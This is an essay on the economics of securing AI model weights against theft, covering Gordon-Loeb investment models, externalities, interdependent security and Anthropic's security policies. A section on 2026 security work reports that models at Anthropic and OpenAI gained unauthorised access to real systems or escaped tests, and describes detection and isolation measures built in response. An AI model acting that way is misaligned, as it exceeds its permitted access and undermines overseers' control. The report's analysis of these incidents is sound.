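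An AI developer may also have more to lose than any of the earlier holders. If a $1 trillion developer's shares fell 34%, as SolarWinds' did, its shareholders would lose $340 billion, enough to make γ small unless the theft led to a catastrophe. But SolarWinds' customers had good reason to be angry, since its product had let the attackers into their systems. A thief who copies weights may not harm the developer's customers, so its shares would probably fall less.

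Finally, these cases are famous because they went badly. Suppose 100 thefts each cost the holder the same amount. In 95, γ is 0.5 because the thief fails to make much use of the copy, and in the other five it is 50. The average is about 3, but someone who studied only the five famous thefts would conclude that γ was 50. A company deciding how much to spend on security doesn't know which kind of theft it will suffer, so the average is the better guide. Secrecy could bias the estimate in the other direction, because a state that uses a stolen copy successfully for years may never appear on a list of cases.

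## Why a firm spends less on security than society would want

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) introduced what became the standard model for deciding how much a company should spend on preventing a theft, given a rough estimate of what the theft would cost it. In the model, a sensible company accepts some risk, because removing the last of it would cost more than it saves. In 2015, Gordon and Loeb extended the model with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou to include losses that fall on outsiders. The extended model uses the external cost ratio γ to calculate how much less a company spends than society would want, although it works much better for ordinary attackers than for states.

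### The company's own choice

*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 article, sets out the model's assumptions. The vulnerability, v, is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing extra on security. A breach costs L, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an extra z lowers the probability from v to S(z, v), the breach function. A developer that considers only its own interests sets L equal to its private loss, L_P.

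The spending cuts the probability of theft by v − S(z, v). Multiplying this by L_P gives the expected saving, and subtracting z gives the net benefit, which the company wants to make as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)]L_P − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending while the next dollar saves more than a dollar, and stop when it saves exactly one:

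−S′(z, v) × L_P = 1

S′, the change in the probability of theft per extra dollar spent on security, is negative. If even the first dollar reduces the company's expected loss by less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

The 2015 paper works through an example with this breach function:

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)

The number α measures how effective the spending is. In the example α is 0.00001, so $100,000 of spending halves the probability of a breach. For this function, S′ is −αv/(αz + 1)², and solving the stopping rule for z gives:

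z = (√(αvL_P) − 1)/α

If v is 0.64, L_P is $400,000 and α is 0.00001, then αvL_P is 2.56. Its square root is 1.6, so the company spends (1.6 − 1)/0.00001, or $60,000. This lowers the probability of a breach from 64% to 40% and cuts the expected loss by $96,000, for a net benefit of $36,000. Spending another $40,000 would lower the probability to 32%, but would cut the expected loss by only another $32,000.

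### Adding the losses of outsiders

To find the best spending for society, we replace L_P with L_P + L_E, where L_E covers harm from misuse and any effect on the AI race:

[v − S(z, v)](L_P + L_E) − z

If outsiders lose as much as the company does, γ is 1 and the total loss is $800,000. Society would then want the company to spend $126,274 on security, slightly more than twice what it chooses to spend.

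These calculations leave out transfers, T, the part of the private loss that someone else gains. Farrow notes in *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* that economists who study crime usually don't count a thief's gains. Leaving out T makes little difference when γ is large, but it matters when the thief is an ordinary commercial rival.

The table extends the example to larger values of γ. Society's cost is the expected loss from a breach plus the money spent on security.

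| γ | Best spending for society | Chance of a breach at that spending | Society's cost if the company spends $60,000 | Society's cost at the best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | 40% | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| 1 | $126,274 | 28% | $380,000 | $352,548 |
| 10 | $431,000 | 12% | $1.82 million | $0.96 million |
| 100 | $1.51 million | 4% | $16.2 million | $3.1 million |

At γ = 1, the company spends less than half of what it should, but this costs society only about $27,000. At γ = 100, underspending costs society about $13 million. Developers can therefore underspend without it mattering very much, depending on γ.

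At γ = 100, the total loss is 101 times the private loss, but the best spending is only about 25 times what the company chooses, because each further dollar reduces the risk by less. In this example, z + $100,000 grows with the square root of the total loss, so it rises roughly tenfold, from $160,000 to about $1.6 million.

This helps somewhat when nobody knows γ. The invented figures for the URENCO theft gave a γ of 30 or 300. In this example, the best spending is $0.79 million if γ is 30 and $2.68 million if it is 300, so a tenfold disagreement about the harm changes the budget by a factor of about 3.4.

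The gap is widest when the private loss is small. Suppose the company would lose $100,000 and outsiders would lose $700,000. The total is still $800,000, so the best spending for society is still $126,274. But the first dollar spent on security would save the company only 64 cents, so it spends nothing. A developer could be in this position if a state stole its weights secretly and took none of its customers.

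### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of breach function they studied, a company should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss on security. The company in the example spends 23% of its $256,000 expected loss. With its breach function, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

The ceiling holds if no dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it did. To see why, let r be the proportion by which the last dollar cuts the remaining probability, S. The stopping rule is then r × S × L = 1. Earlier dollars cut the probability at least as fast, so S can be no higher than v × e^(−rz). Combining the two gives:

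z ≤ vL × rz × e^(−rz)

Whatever the value of rz, the product rz × e^(−rz) is never more than 1/e, so z is never more than vL/e.

We can calculate society's ceiling the same way, using the total loss to the developer and outsiders. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of suffering a theft that would cost it $5 billion and outsiders $50 billion. The developer's expected loss is $4 billion, so its ceiling is about $1.5 billion. Society's expected loss is $44 billion, so its ceiling is about $16 billion. A measure that costs between $1.5 billion and $16 billion might be worth buying for society, but never for the developer. The best amount to spend may be far below either ceiling.

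A company may also spend less when it is more vulnerable. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where the model originated, notes that security spending may bring the best return on information with a medium level of vulnerability. The second of Gordon and Loeb's families, S = v^(αz + 1), shows this pattern. Suppose α is 0.00001 as before and the loss is $1 million. If the chance of a breach without any spending is 50%, the company should spend about $180,000, and if it is 80%, about $260,000. If it is 90%, the company should spend nothing, because spending $100,000 would lower the chance only to 81% and save $90,000 in expected losses. A developer that thinks a determined state will almost certainly succeed may give up on stopping it for the same reason.

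### All or nothing against a state

The assumption that the first dollar spent on security helps most is probably wrong when a state makes the theft a top priority. If a thief with enough time and skill can find whichever of the 38 ways of attacking a model that RAND lists is still open, closing half of them may achieve very little. For example, isolating the network doesn't help much if an employee can carry the weights out of the building. The risk may fall sharply only when the last few measures are in place.

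Suppose a full security programme costs $5 billion and cuts the probability of theft from 80% to 40%. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and outsiders $50 billion. The developer's loss could be the $50 billion fall in company value from the earlier example, multiplied by a 10% chance that anyone discovers the theft. The table shows what happens if the developer buys only part of the programme.

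| Spending | Chance of theft | Net benefit to the developer | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| $1 billion | 79% | −$0.95 billion | −$0.45 billion |
| $3 billion | 75% | −$2.75 billion | −$0.25 billion |
| $5 billion | 40% | −$3 billion | $17 billion |

The complete programme saves the developer 0.4 × $5 billion, or $2 billion, which is less than it costs, so the developer rejects it. Including outsiders' losses raises the saving to 0.4 × $55 billion, or $22 billion, more than four times the programme's cost. However, a half-finished programme is worse than none for both the developer and society.

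Gordon and Loeb's stopping rule would give the wrong answer here. The first billion dollars saves society only $0.55 billion, so anyone who checked only whether the next dollar was worthwhile would never start. We have to compare whole programmes instead. Let K be the cost of the programme and Δ the reduction in the probability of theft (Δ stood for the leader's margin in the model of teams cutting corners). The developer buys the programme if:

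Δ × L_P > K

Society benefits if:

Δ × (L_P + L_E) > K

In this example, the threshold for both losses is $5 billion/0.4, or $12.5 billion. The developer wrongly rejects the programme only when its own loss is below this threshold and the total loss is above it. If its own loss is above the threshold, it buys the programme without outside pressure. Here, it would do so if the chance of discovery were above 25% instead of 10%.

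In such a case, small changes in incentives may not affect the developer's spending. A charge that made the developer bear $5 billion of the outsiders' losses would raise the programme's value to it from $2 billion to $4 billion, still less than the programme's cost. In the smooth model, the same charge would always increase spending by a developer that already spent something.

The 37% ceiling doesn't apply either, because the last $2 billion cuts the remaining risk by a much larger percentage than the first $3 billion. Suppose the total loss were $13 billion. With an 80% chance of theft, the expected loss would be $10.4 billion and the ceiling would be about $3.8 billion. But the $5 billion programme would reduce the expected loss by $5.2 billion, so it would be worth buying.

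Whether the programme is worthwhile for society depends on Δ, the amount by which it cuts the probability of theft, which nobody has measured for a state's top-priority operation. Δ would have to be more than about nine percentage points. If the sceptics among RAND's experts are right and it is only five points, the programme is worth $2.75 billion to society, which is less than it costs, and the developer is right to reject it even though a theft would do $50 billion of harm to outsiders.

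Real defences probably fall between the smooth model and this one. A developer may spend close to the right amount on stopping ordinary attackers but almost nothing on the extra protection needed to stop a state.

### When the thief can go elsewhere

Gordon and Loeb treat the risk of a breach at one firm as unaffected by security at other firms. But if several laboratories hold similar models, better security at one may only send the thief to another.

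Shim's doctoral dissertation, *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (2010), shows how companies can spend too much on security when each tries to avoid being the easier target. In the model, two identical companies face attackers who prefer the weaker target. Each company's protection depends on its own spending, z₁, multiplied by the ratio of its spending to the other company's, z₁/z₂. If the two start out equal and one raises its spending by 1%, its protection increases by about 2%, because it also drives some attackers to its rival. The rival has the same incentive, so both spend more and neither gains an advantage.

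Without the risk aversion that Shim also allows for, each company behaves as if a breach would cost it twice as much. In the earlier example, a company with a $400,000 loss would spend $126,274 instead of $60,000. If a breach harmed no outsiders, more than half of the $126,274 would be wasted on competing to be the less attractive target.

The overspending shrinks as the harm to outsiders grows, and it disappears at γ = 1, where society's loss from each breach is twice the company's. At that point the two companies spend the right amount, but only because they are competing to avoid attack rather than accounting for outsiders' losses. Above γ = 1, they again spend too little. The exact threshold depends on Shim's formula, but under other formulas too, competition to avoid attack raises spending, neglect of outsiders' losses lowers it, and either effect could be larger.

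The evidence for overspending is weak. Shim tested some of the theory on Korean surveys from 2007 and 2008, and found that companies facing targeted attacks invested less in security than companies facing untargeted attacks such as viruses. That is hard to reconcile with likely targets competing to outspend each other, although surveys can't measure how much either group should have spent. Perhaps companies that invested less attracted more targeted attacks because they were easier to break into. Shim also acknowledges that some hackers prefer the hardest target because it improves their reputation, a preference that would reverse the theoretical result.

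If attackers can't tell which targets are weak, security at one company may protect the others. In *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams model attackers who choose targets at random and keep attacking until another attack would be unprofitable. When one company improves its defences, the average attack becomes less profitable, some attackers give up, and every company faces fewer attacks. Each company ignores this benefit to the others, so it spends less on security than society would want.

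A small increase in every company's security spending can bring a large gain. In the baseline example, a successful attack costs a company 10 units, and an attack costs the attacker 1% of the possible reward. Each company spends about 4.4 units and still has a 23% chance of a breach, for a total cost of about 6.6 units. If every company spent 4.6 units, attacking would no longer be profitable, and each company's total cost would fall to 4.6 units. No company would choose this alone, because its own spending has little effect on the number of attackers.

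This kind of deterrence works against criminals who weigh whether an attack is worthwhile. It works less well against a state, which may value a frontier model so highly that stealing it would be worthwhile despite any realistic defence. A state also has spies who can find out which laboratory has weak security.

### Laboratories that depend on each other

Companies can also put each other at risk directly. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this problem in 2003 and called it interdependent security. Their usual example was an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but accepts transferred bags from an airline that doesn't. AI developers might expose each other to risk through a cloud company, security contractor or software supplier that several of them use.

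Suppose two laboratories share such a supplier. A laboratory that doesn't invest in security has a 50% chance of a direct break-in and also creates a 40% chance that a thief reaches the other laboratory through the supplier. A theft costs the victim $5 billion, and a second theft adds nothing to its loss. Security that stops direct break-ins costs $2 billion.

If the other laboratory has already invested, the only danger is a direct break-in. Investing removes that 50% risk and saves an expected $2.5 billion, which is more than it costs. If the other laboratory hasn't invested, the chance of theft is 70% without security (50% directly, plus 40% of the remaining 50% through the other laboratory) and 40% with it. Investing then saves an expected $1.5 billion (0.3 × $5 billion), which is less than it costs, so each laboratory invests only if it expects the other to.

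Two outcomes are therefore stable. If both invest, each pays $2 billion and nobody steals anything. If neither invests, each has an expected loss of $3.5 billion. Pym and colleagues summarise Kunreuther and Heal's work on what could tip a group from the dangerous outcome to the safe one. In this example, persuading or paying one laboratory would be enough, because the other would then invest out of self-interest.

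A thief who picks the weaker target can create the same pattern without any shared supplier. Take two laboratories that would each lose $10 billion, and a state that will attack only one of them. If both are unprotected, the state picks at random and succeeds 80% of the time, so each laboratory has a 40% risk. The first to buy the $5 billion programme removes its own risk, because the state attacks the other, but this cuts its expected loss by only $4 billion, so neither wants to go first. Once one has bought the programme, the other faces the full 80% risk. If it buys the programme too, the state again picks at random but succeeds only 40% of the time, so the second laboratory's risk falls to 20%. That cuts its expected loss by $6 billion, which is more than the programme costs.

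*System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), by the economist Hal Varian, examines how a group's protection depends on its members' efforts. In what Varian called the weakest-link case, the least effort determines everyone's safety. For example, if several landowners each build a section of a flood wall, raising one section doesn't help when water comes over a lower one. Every owner therefore builds only as high as the owner who has the least to gain relative to the cost. If safety depended instead on the owners' combined effort, the one with the most to gain would do the work and the others would benefit without contributing.

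If a state needs only one frontier model and doesn't care whose it takes, outsiders face a weakest-link problem, because their safety depends on the least secure laboratory. Suppose two laboratories hold equally good models, each with an 80% chance of losing its weights if the state attacks. If only one buys the $5 billion programme, the state attacks the other and still succeeds 80% of the time, so the spending doesn't reduce the risk to society. If both buy it, the chance falls to 40%. If a theft causes a total loss of $55 billion, the two programmes together cost $10 billion and reduce the expected loss by $22 billion.

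A state may not have to choose between laboratories, because the most capable countries run enough operations each year to try every leading developer. Suppose a state attacks three laboratories and has an independent 50% chance of success at each. The chance that it steals at least one model is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If one laboratory cuts its risk to 10%, the chance that the state steals at least one model falls only to 77.5%. If all three do, it falls to about 27%.

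Security at one laboratory is therefore worth most to outsiders when the other laboratories are already secure. If two of the three have cut their risk of theft to 10%, the third can lower the chance that at least one model is stolen from about 60% to 27% by doing the same. That reduction is more than three times what the first laboratory achieved, though the third spends no more.

### Which case fits frontier laboratories

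How much one company's security reduces total harm depends on how similar the models are and what the thief wants. A criminal who wants a reasonably capable model may well steal from a less secure laboratory instead, or download an open-weight model. The company's security then does little to reduce the total harm, and some of the spending may be wasteful in the way Shim describes.

Displacement matters less when one laboratory is far ahead. Suppose the theft of a rival's older model would cost the rival $5 billion and outsiders only $20 billion. Before the leader buys the $5 billion security programme, the expected loss from an attack on the leader is 0.8 × $55 billion, or $44 billion. If the programme leads the state to switch to the rival, where it succeeds 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.8 × $25 billion, or $20 billion. If the state still attacks the leader, the expected loss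 is 0.4 × $55 billion, or $22 billion. The programme therefore reduces society's expected loss by more than $20 billion whichever target the state chooses.

For the leading American developers, whose best models are often close in ability, the weakest-link case probably best describes the harm to outsiders from theft by states. Each developer still has some reason not to be the weakest, because it has its own lead and customers to protect. Developers seem unlikely to overspend on defences against states, since that would require the harm to outsiders to be small compared with the developer's own loss, and attackers to have so few resources that they had to choose between targets. This is a judgement about which assumptions look more realistic, as no study seems to have tested any of these models of security spending on AI laboratories.

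If this is right, a careful developer can't solve the problem alone. Even if it pays for excellent security, a state might steal an equally capable model from a competitor. The careful developer would bear part of the loss, because the theft would shorten its lead.

### Two economic models from 2026

Economists have started to study AI companies' spending on safety and security more directly. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one company that provides a model to several competing businesses. In his example, travel agencies use the model as a chatbot that may embarrass them by giving customers unqualified legal advice. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra training to make this less likely.

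The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its competitors, which helps the agency but not the industry. Shim's companies are in a similar race, but they compete to avoid attackers rather than to win customers. The provider may invest too little, because it must bargain with the agencies over its fees and receives only part of the value its investment creates.

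A provider would probably find it even harder to recover the cost of protecting its weights. A travel agency will pay something for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, because it benefits directly. But as long as its own data is safe, the agency gains little when the provider stops a foreign state from copying the model.

Tsoy models accidents with the mathematical form Gordon and Loeb used for breaches, and finds that minimum safety requirements increase total investment but may drive the provider out of the market if too strict. The model doesn't include thieves or catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to consumers. Its results therefore can't show whether a developer spends too little on protecting its weights from theft by a state.

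*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security, and it includes breaches and harm to outsiders. Wider use makes the company more productive, but it also gives attackers more ways in and makes a breach more damaging. If the AI becomes more capable and the company gives it more access without properly controlling that access, the company may even choose to use it less.

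Choi multiplies the company's loss by 1 + e to include outsiders' losses, so e plays the same role as γ. In his illustration for financial services, e is 1. In arbitrary units, the company chooses an AI use level of 1.84 and spends 1.07 on security, which leaves a 63% chance of a breach through its AI systems. His formulas imply that society would prefer an AI use level of about 0.53 and security spending of about 0.65, with a 45% chance of a breach. The company would then spend more than twice as much on security per unit of AI, but less in total because it would use much less AI.

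This adds an option that Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out. A company can reduce the risk to outsiders by having less to attack as well as by better guarding what it has, so a larger security budget isn't always the best response to a high γ. An AI developer might keep fewer copies of its weights, give fewer employees access to them, or postpone training a model it can't yet protect.

In both models, the first dollar of security is the most effective, so they don't apply to a programme that works only when it is complete. They also leave out attackers who choose between targets. Choi makes the damage from a breach proportional to how widely the company uses AI, so the loss from stealing a model that nobody uses yet would be zero. That assumption is reasonable for a bank whose AI systems can reach customers' accounts, but a thief who wants a developer's weights needs only one copy, and the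 most valuable weights may belong to a model that the developer hasn't released.

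## What AI developers spend, promise and leave out

The theory in the previous section predicts that a developer will spend sensibly on stopping ordinary thieves and too little on stopping a state that makes stealing its model a top priority. What Anthropic has published about its security broadly fits this prediction. But it would also fit other explanations, such as a lack of the necessary technology, and Anthropic's policies don't contain the figures needed to test the prediction directly.

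### Staff and budgets

Ideally we would compare a developer's security budget with its expected loss from theft. The closest figure is a staffing estimate in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic expected that about 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It didn't report how many actually did. Version 3.4 (2026) neither repeats the estimate nor sets a budget.

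In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalled that he was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team in 2022, and that the team had grown to a few dozen people by February 2024. He guessed that SL5, the security level meant to stop a state's top-priority operation, would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and a yearly budget of $60 billion, and each security employee costs $1 million a year. Having 5–10% of staff work on security would cost $250 million to $500 million a year, while a third of the budget would be $20 billion. In the previous section's example, a complete security programme saved the developer $2 billion and society $22 billion, so a single year at $20 billion would use up nearly all of society's saving. If Ladish's guess is right, full protection might be poor value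 even counting outsiders' losses. But he made that guess when AI budgets were much smaller, and the cost of guarding weights may not have grown as fast as the cost of chips.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. They expected this to cost relatively little and to make the company more accountable. Outsiders could also compare the committed amount with the size of the risk.

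### The thieves Anthropic plans for

Anthropic has been more open about which attackers it tries to stop. It designed its ASL-3 security standard to protect weights against activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and states that use broad, untargeted attacks. The standard doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, nor does it cover about ten other groups with state-level resources that can exploit previously unknown software flaws.

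In 2025 Anthropic justified this by saying that further testing should confirm its models wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That argument is reasonable for a state that already employs weapons experts, but less convincing for one that wants to catch up in AI or might leak its copy of the weights to less skilled people.

Version 2.2 also narrowed which insiders the standard covers. Anthropic previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working under a state's influence. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has access to the systems that process weights, or can request temporary access, largely regardless of skill. The standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an employee with sensitive access,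 so ASL-3 demands less than SL3 in this respect, despite the similar name.

Anthropic argued that a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give many people an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. However, one employee who published a copy would also give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet, and it came in the same month that the company activated ASL-3.

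A year later, Anthropic's protections still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered flaws, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic reported that neither it nor any other frontier developer could currently protect against them. It may not know how secure its competitors are, but it has little reason to understate its own defences.

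The risk report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how well those controls work, although publishing the caveats could help a thief. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. Measures that protect its sales may therefore lead some attackers to go after its weights instead.

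### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Three of the policy's four capability thresholds involve the theft of weights.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
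| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at ASL-3 or better | Guard against opportunistic theft, and show that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse, and advise policymakers | Security roughly at SL4 |
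| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research extreme security measures, and keep central records that AI checks for threats | Security roughly at SL4, with controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

Anthropic's own plan promises no specific level of theft protection above ASL-3. SL4, which should stop states' routine operations, appears only in the recommendations for the whole industry. Even SL4 may be too low for the last row, because states would probably make stealing a model that automates AI research a top priority. Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety agreement, so it could later recommend more than SL4, or less if rival states joined such an agreement.

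The company attributes this split to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all developers acted but each loses by acting alone. If one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The weakest-link model supports part of this argument, since securing one laboratory does little to protect outsiders when a state can steal an equally good model elsewhere. But every developer could use the same argument to avoid paying for better security.

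When it announced the new approach, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced ASL-3 unilaterally at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. This is close to what the theory predicts, since the developer pays for the cheaper protection itself and makes the more expensive protection depend on others acting too.

Williams and Freund explain that the older policy committed Anthropic to protection against states, with an escape clause if competitors did less. Anthropic now commits to weaker protections and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They note that it has not weakened its existing protections, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises too without becoming more open.

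Version 3.4 does contain some promises that depend on competitors, mainly for models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their overall protection, delaying if necessary.
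- If one competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises resemble the earlier example of two laboratories that each invest in security only if they expect the other to. Promising to match a rival's security helps keep both laboratories secure once they have invested, but if both promise only to match, neither has to invest first. Anthropic also needs to know how secure its competitors are, which is difficult when they keep the details secret to guard against theft.

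According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in total that have followed it. These companies don't necessarily all exclude the same attackers or make the same promises depend on their rivals. In the essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage observed that some companies admitted they couldn't yet stop sophisticated attackers but were working towards it, while others didn't even aspire to stop them.

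### Security work in 2026

Anthropic began a major security effort in early April 2026, months before its models' unauthorised actions during tests became public. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that its product teams stopped developing most new features. According to the post, the engineers' move was part of the April effort, which most teams had completed by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as news in August.

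Several of the April measures protect directly against theft. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

The August measures mainly responded to the behaviour of Anthropic's own models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because a mistake in an outside company's setup had given them internet access. Anthropic paused some tests and training, and built a program that detects and blocks attempts to leave a test environment. It moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to follow new rules. It later added tests for this behaviour,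 which it had failed to catch before release.

Most of these measures are meant to contain a model rather than prevent its theft, though some can do both. Blocking outgoing traffic, for example, can stop an AI agent from reaching the internet and an intruder from sending out the weights. But a program that detects a model probing its test environment won't stop an employee from copying the weights.

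In August, OpenAI also announced plans to improve security after its own agents escaped a test, ITPro reported. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure that month. That would be a large investment, but we don't know how much of their work protects weights.

A letter published by Rep. Casar's office criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to detect the earliest of its incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its test records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents are a reason to doubt that Anthropic would quickly notice a careful thief, although they are weak evidence about how closely it watches its weights because they happened in another company's test environment.

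Anthropic is also studying much stronger protection. In an earlier version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, it said that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it. In May it postponed this research to improve its ordinary defences first, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security. It had spent most of that effort measuring how much productivity it would lose, rather than adding equally strong physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, and aims to finish most of its wider security improvements by July 2027.

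The April effort is evidence against the simplest version of the underinvestment argument. A company with little to lose from poor security would hardly have stopped work on most new features to improve it. But the effort also improved reliability and protected customer data, which customers would pay for even if they didn't care about stolen weights.

### Brundage's case for protecting weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage says developers can protect weights from sophisticated state attackers without slowing research too much, though some people doubt this. He thinks it would cost too much to protect most research ideas, since an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights can't be leaked this way because a model can have a trillion of them, too many for anyone to memorise.

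The weights of a model that size take up a few terabytes. If a data centre limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days. Almost all users, and even most researchers, can work with a model without direct access to its weights, so the developer could let questions and answers through while keeping the weights inside.

A speed limit isn't enough on its own, because a busy service has to send out a lot of text. At about four bytes per token, a data centre producing a million tokens a second has to send four megabytes a second. A thief who took over that whole connection could send out two terabytes in less than six days. Brundage therefore also proposes hardware and software at both ends of each cable that let through only approved kinds of data. Anthropic's prototype for checking that answers come from a particular set of weights might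 help by making it harder to disguise stolen data as ordinary answers.

Brundage points out that governments have protected nuclear weapons from thieves while keeping them ready for use, and that organisations routinely protect cryptographic keys on which much of the internet depends. These examples show that a valuable secret can be useful without being easy to copy, though neither is a close match for AI. A key is tiny and does a very narrow job, whereas a popular model answers questions constantly on many machines.

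He also answers the objection that protecting weights is pointless if rivals can distil a model or build a similar one cheaply. He argues that distilled models may fall short of the original, and that some models' weights will always be worth protecting because the models were expensive to train or do sensitive work. He wants the strictest protection only for those few models.

Brundage's plan depends partly on confidential computing, which keeps weights protected while the model runs. When he wrote, he noted that it didn't yet work at the scale of leading models and needed much more testing. He recommended that governments help pay for it and for free, well-documented designs that many companies could use. He makes a good case that weights can be protected in principle, but he doesn't show that a company could buy adequate protection today.

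### Four explanations for weak protection against states

Brundage acknowledges that a theft the public never hears about might harm users and national security while the company loses nothing, which is the external cost explanation. Ladish similarly thought companies' incentives might be enough for SL3, and perhaps for SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5. Anthropic's policy fits this explanation well, since it promises only ASL-3 and makes anything stronger depend on others.

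Developers may also avoid strong security because it slows research. Brundage considers this a bigger drawback than the cost of staff or equipment. If fewer employees can see the weights, fewer can help improve the model, and researchers who find the rules too annoying may join a competitor. He argues that no company could accept a measure that slowed its work by half, though he thinks most measures would slow it much less.

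Part of what strong security costs an AI developer is a transfer to rivals. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on security staff and equipment, and the measures slow its research enough for a competitor to take $10 billion of its profit. The developer loses $13 billion, of which only $3 billion is a loss to society. If every developer adopted the same measures at once, none would gain an advantage. Slower research might still harm society by delaying useful discoveries, or benefit it by making the AI race safer.

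Missing technology is the best explanation for why nobody has reached SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024. It is a less convincing explanation for SL4, because Gekker and colleagues estimated that developers could reach that level in two to three years with private money. External costs may be part of the reason the technology is missing. As Brundage points out, companies invest too little in research when most of its benefits go to others.

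Finally, developers may not know how often states try to steal from them. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $30 billion, and a $5 billion programme would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 80%, the programme saves the developer an expected $12 billion and is worth buying. A developer that believes the chance is 20% expects to save $3 billion and doesn't buy it. That developer underspends even if a theft would harm no outsiders, and a government briefing could correct its estimate.

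Anthropic does know a lot about some attackers. In September, Anthropic (2026) described hackers who had misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and said it had shared intelligence with authorities. But the company can know who uses Claude to attack others without knowing who is trying to break into its own systems. It lists states as outside its protections, so it has clearly considered them, but it may still underestimate how often they try to break in.

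These explanations predict different responses to the same events:

| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on outsiders | Spending rises when developers have to pay for outsiders' losses | Anthropic promises only ASL-3 alone, but this also fits the other explanations |
| Security slows research | Developers adopt a measure once it stops slowing them down, or once rivals adopt it too | Anthropic has tested the loss of productivity, but its roadmap gives no figure |
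| The technology doesn't exist | Developers already use the best protection available and adopt better tools as soon as they work | Strong for SL5, weaker for SL4 |
| Developers lack threat intelligence | Spending rises after a government briefing, with no change in who pays for the harm | Little; the data that Khanna requested on attempted thefts could help |

External costs and slower research seem the most likely explanations for developers' reluctance to adopt SL4, but Anthropic's collective action argument combines the two. An agreement requiring all leading developers to adopt SL4 at the same time would help to distinguish them. If developers welcomed the agreement and paid willingly, fear of falling behind rivals was probably the main obstacle. If they resisted even though nobody would fall behind and the productivity loss was small, the more likely reason would be that most of the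 benefit goes to outsiders.

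## Making developers pay: liability, insurance and charges

If developers underspend on security because a theft mostly hurts other people, the obvious remedy is to make them pay for that harm. A government could charge them for the risk, courts could order them to compensate victims, or insurers could set premiums according to how well each developer guards its weights. Compensation helps victims, but it makes theft less likely only if the developer expects to have to pay and improves its security beforehand.

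### The ideal charge

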